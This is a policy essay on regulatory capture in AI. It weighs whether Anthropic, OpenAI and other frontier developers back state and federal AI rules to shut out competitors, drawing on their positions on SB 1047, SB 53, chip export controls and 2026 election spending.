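Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* attacked Amodei for opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. The libertarian magazine argued that dozens of state transparency laws would burden developers, and warned the public about rules that protect established companies' profits. However, Amodei had asked for a federal transparency standard, which would require companies to publish information but would not keep anyone off the market.

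In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller argued that only wealthy companies could afford mandatory testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complex compliance system. But the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would exempt a start-up that small from testing. It could still suffer if an agency blocked an open-weight model its product relied on.

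Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI plan, paid more attention to how each rule worked. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because developers who publish a model's weights cannot guarantee how other people will use it. He viewed the state's SB 53 more favorably and considered it more restrained.

Replying to Sacks and Baker in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and that many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs. He accepted that the need for computing power tends to concentrate the AI industry, but did not think this would leave only one or a few companies. He argued that whether regulation makes concentration worse depends on its provisions.

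### Four tests

A company's statements about its motives are weak evidence, because a cynical company would say the same things as a sincere one. The answers to four questions about its conduct are better evidence.

1. Does the rule forbid sales that the company makes now? If so, the company is giving something up.
2. Do the costs fall more heavily on small companies? If so, the rule may protect the company from competition even if nobody intended that.
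3. Does the company still back the rule when a bill is close to passing? General support for regulation costs nothing until then.
4. Does the company, or do its leaders, fund people who oppose similar rules?

The table shows where five companies stood on four of the main disputes. SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have made developers liable for some catastrophes.

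| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Biden's rule on chip exports (2025) | Letter defending open-weight models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after changes | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws | Wanted it tighter | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted it | Wanted more countries exempt from limits | Signed late |
| Google | Asked for major changes | Wanted it | Opposed | Signed late |
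| Microsoft | Asked for major changes | Lobbyists reportedly sought it | Wanted more countries exempt from limits | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbyists reportedly sought it | Did not publish its view | Signed |

### Which sales the rules would stop

Limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would not forbid any sale Anthropic makes now, because it has already refused such work, and they would take business from the competitors that replaced it. So Anthropic fails the test on a strict reading. But it refused the work before any law required it to, and the government punished it for doing so, which is better evidence of sincerity than giving up sales later under a law. The test should therefore also count sales a company has recently given up.

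Microsoft's 2020 call for a national law on facial recognition is less convincing by this test, because the company was not selling the technology to US police departments at the time. However, it had earlier turned down a California police agency.

Anthropic could be hurt by the rule it proposed. Its main products would have to be tested before release, and an agency could block a new Claude model while a competitor's passed.

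Chip export controls forbid sales by Nvidia, not Anthropic, and they help Anthropic by slowing Chinese developers, whose open-weight models compete with Claude. They may also leave more chips for American buyers while Anthropic is short of computing power. But Anthropic has also made a sacrifice, giving up revenue by cutting off Chinese-owned companies.

The other companies' views on chips also matched their interests. Google, one of the largest American cloud providers, complained that the Biden rule placed "disproportionate burdens" on those providers (Meyer 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*).

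Nvidia's success shows that companies can also profit by getting rules loosened. In December 2025, President Trump let it sell a more powerful chip to China after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipments of the more powerful chip to China.

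The letter on open-weight models fits the same pattern. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run these models, Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, and Meta has published several of its own. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the most prominent company not to sign. Critics took this as proof that it wanted to restrict competitors, although Amodei has rejected a ban on open-weight models. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, which also mostly sell closed models, abstained at first and signed later.

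### Who would bear the costs

Lawmakers have mostly aimed frontier AI bills at the largest companies. SB 1047's $100 million threshold excluded nearly every start-up, and SB 53's strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress released a draft bill that would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

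These exemptions fit Stigler's observation that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so they often get better terms under regulation. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. So AI companies that ask for small-business exemptions may only be asking for what legislators would probably give anyway.

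The exemptions help a company less once it is large enough to lose them, which is just when it becomes a serious competitor. Suppose testing and audits cost a developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion, but 4% of the revenue of a company that has just passed $500 million.

Rules can also burden small companies they do not cover. Many start-ups build products by adapting open-weight models. Under early versions of SB 1047, the original developer could have been responsible for what some of these start-ups did with its models, which would have given it a reason to stop publishing them. Legislators later changed the bill so that anyone who spent at least $10 million adapting a model would take on that responsibility.

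### Support when a bill is close to passing

OpenAI's record is the weakest here. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate panel that the government should license the development of the most powerful AI models. In 2022, however, OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, shortly before the final vote on SB 1047, OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor to oppose it, arguing that the federal government should set the rules.

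That was a defensible reason, since AI models cross state lines. But by March 2025 OpenAI was asking the Trump administration for a voluntary federal framework that would override state laws, and Meyer noted that OpenAI no longer wanted federal legislation. OpenAI returned to supporting binding rules in its June 2026 framework.

Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047. In July 2024 it objected to creating a new state agency and to letting the state sue developers over poor safety practices before any disaster had happened. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain. He sent the letter when it could still influence the governor and while OpenAI and Meta were opposing the bill, though a critic could call it faint support for a bill that Anthropic had weakened. Newsom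 vetoed it in September.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European commitments. But SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to keep doing what it already did, so the company gave up little by endorsing it.

New York's RAISE Act was a harder case because its original form would have barred some releases. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized it as too broad and said it might harm smaller companies, though the bill exempted them. Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had endorsed the stricter version, welcomed the act after Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53.

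Frontier developers have therefore been most enthusiastic about laws that changed little. Anthropic did more than its competitors to support bills that were about to become law, but none of those bills would have made it turn away a customer. Developers' support for regulation may soon face a stricter test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would make AI companies owe a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Every large developer would want some of these provisions and dislike others.

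### Where the money went

For years the frontier start-ups spent little on lobbying the federal government. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million, while Meta reported more than $24 million across all issues. These figures exclude spending on state lobbying, trade groups and elections.

The industry spent far more in the 2026 elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from groups that want lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter safeguards. Some of the groups that want stricter safeguards have no connection to AI companies.

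The largest network favoring lighter regulation, Leading the Future, wants a single national AI law that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that it also aimed to punish lawmakers who push state rules. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. In 2023, Andreessen had warned about AI companies that want the government to protect them from competition, but three years later he was funding the same campaign as the president of one of the largest AI companies.

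Anthropic is a significant backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave the group $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be used for elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for one purpose can spend more of its other money on elections.

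The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge counted $21.3 million in total, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave a higher figure. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

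The conflict between public statements and political spending is clearest at OpenAI. The company says that democratic governments should set the rules for AI, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against a state legislator who had written such rules. OpenAI's defenders can point out that Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and that someone can support one federal law while opposing fifty state ones. But in June 2026 Congress was not close to passing an AI safety law, so blocking state laws would have left little to replace them.

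Meta also set up its own super PACs in 2025 and promised tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. This was consistent with its opposition to SB 1047. Google and Microsoft are harder to judge because some of their influence passes through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, was still campaigning for a single national rulebook in November, after defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

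Anthropic passes this test, since it and Amodei funded groups that support the kind of rules it asks for. But a company trying to capture regulation would spend its money the same way. The test can expose a company whose spending contradicts its public position, but it cannot show that a consistent company is sincere.

The money may not have achieved much. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Voters cared about AI, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) found it unclear how strongly the issue affected the congressional results.

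### Why mixed motives do not settle the question

Legislators have to judge a rule by its effects, whatever the motives of the company proposing it. Even if Anthropic wanted every rule it proposes only to hurt its competitors, a ban on mass surveillance would still protect the people whom an agency would otherwise track. A badly written testing law could drive out good competitors even if Anthropic's motives were entirely pure. Legislators can still use a company's motives to decide how far to trust its evidence and whose details to check.

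Conversable Economist (2022) summarizes a similar argument by the economist Sam Peltzman, who kept much of Stigler's theory but thought it too absolute. Peltzman pointed out that rules can improve health or safety and still favor large companies. Many small banks disappeared after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010. American drug approval is expensive, and established drug makers can afford it far more easily than small innovators, but few people conclude that drug makers should sell untested drugs.

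Whether such a rule is justified depends on the danger it addresses. A rule that slightly raises prices and keeps out a few competitors may be well worth having if it prevents an engineered epidemic, but it would not be if it only stopped chatbots from giving rude answers.

Kahn defends regulation by noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a frontier AI company costs far more to start than a restaurant. The price of chips and electricity already keeps most companies out, so a few million dollars of testing would exclude few others. That price also leaves few competitors, so losing one would do more harm than losing a restaurant.

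### Rules that protect incumbents less

Legislators can best reduce the advantage to large companies by narrowly banning specific uses. A company obeys a ban on mass surveillance by not selling that service, which costs a small company no more than a large one and requires no compliance department. Testing requirements and duties to screen customers have fixed costs, which burden small companies most. Rules that would help a company refuse a dangerous customer are therefore often the hardest to use against small competitors, as long as legislators name the banned use clearly.

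When fixed costs are unavoidable, regulators can exempt companies below a size threshold and increase duties gradually above it, so that companies crossing the threshold don't face a sudden burden. Anthropic's idea of a common fund for evaluators could also help if each company paid in proportion to its revenue.

Thresholds also go out of date. Only a few models had used 10^25 calculations in training by 2023, but dozens had by 2025. Without the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's proposal, the rule would soon apply to companies far from the frontier.

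An expiry date forces legislators to look again at such numbers. Yandle argued that regulation is hard to remove because those who won the long political fight over it will defend it. If a law expires after five years, the companies that benefit have to win that fight again. But they may be better organized by then than small companies or the public, and a ban on a dangerous use could lapse because Congress was busy. Expiry dates therefore suit testing procedures and thresholds better than bans on uses.

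Outside enforcement keeps companies from judging their own competitors, as dentists in North Carolina did when they drove out cheaper teeth whiteners. The Brookings commentary *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends standards that companies help write under government supervision. It cites the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Public agencies can also shut out competitors, as the airline board did when it let in no new major carrier for three decades. Companies that a regulator shuts out therefore need a way to challenge it in court, which Anthropic's proposal would allow.

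A federal law can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The House draft of June 2026 would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weak federal rule that is also a ceiling could protect companies from stronger state rules while looking like regulation.

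Developers reasonably object to fifty different sets of state tests and reports, which would be hardest on small companies. That objection does not apply to state bans on particular uses, because a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. Congress could standardize the tests and reports and still let states forbid their own police departments from using AI for mass surveillance.
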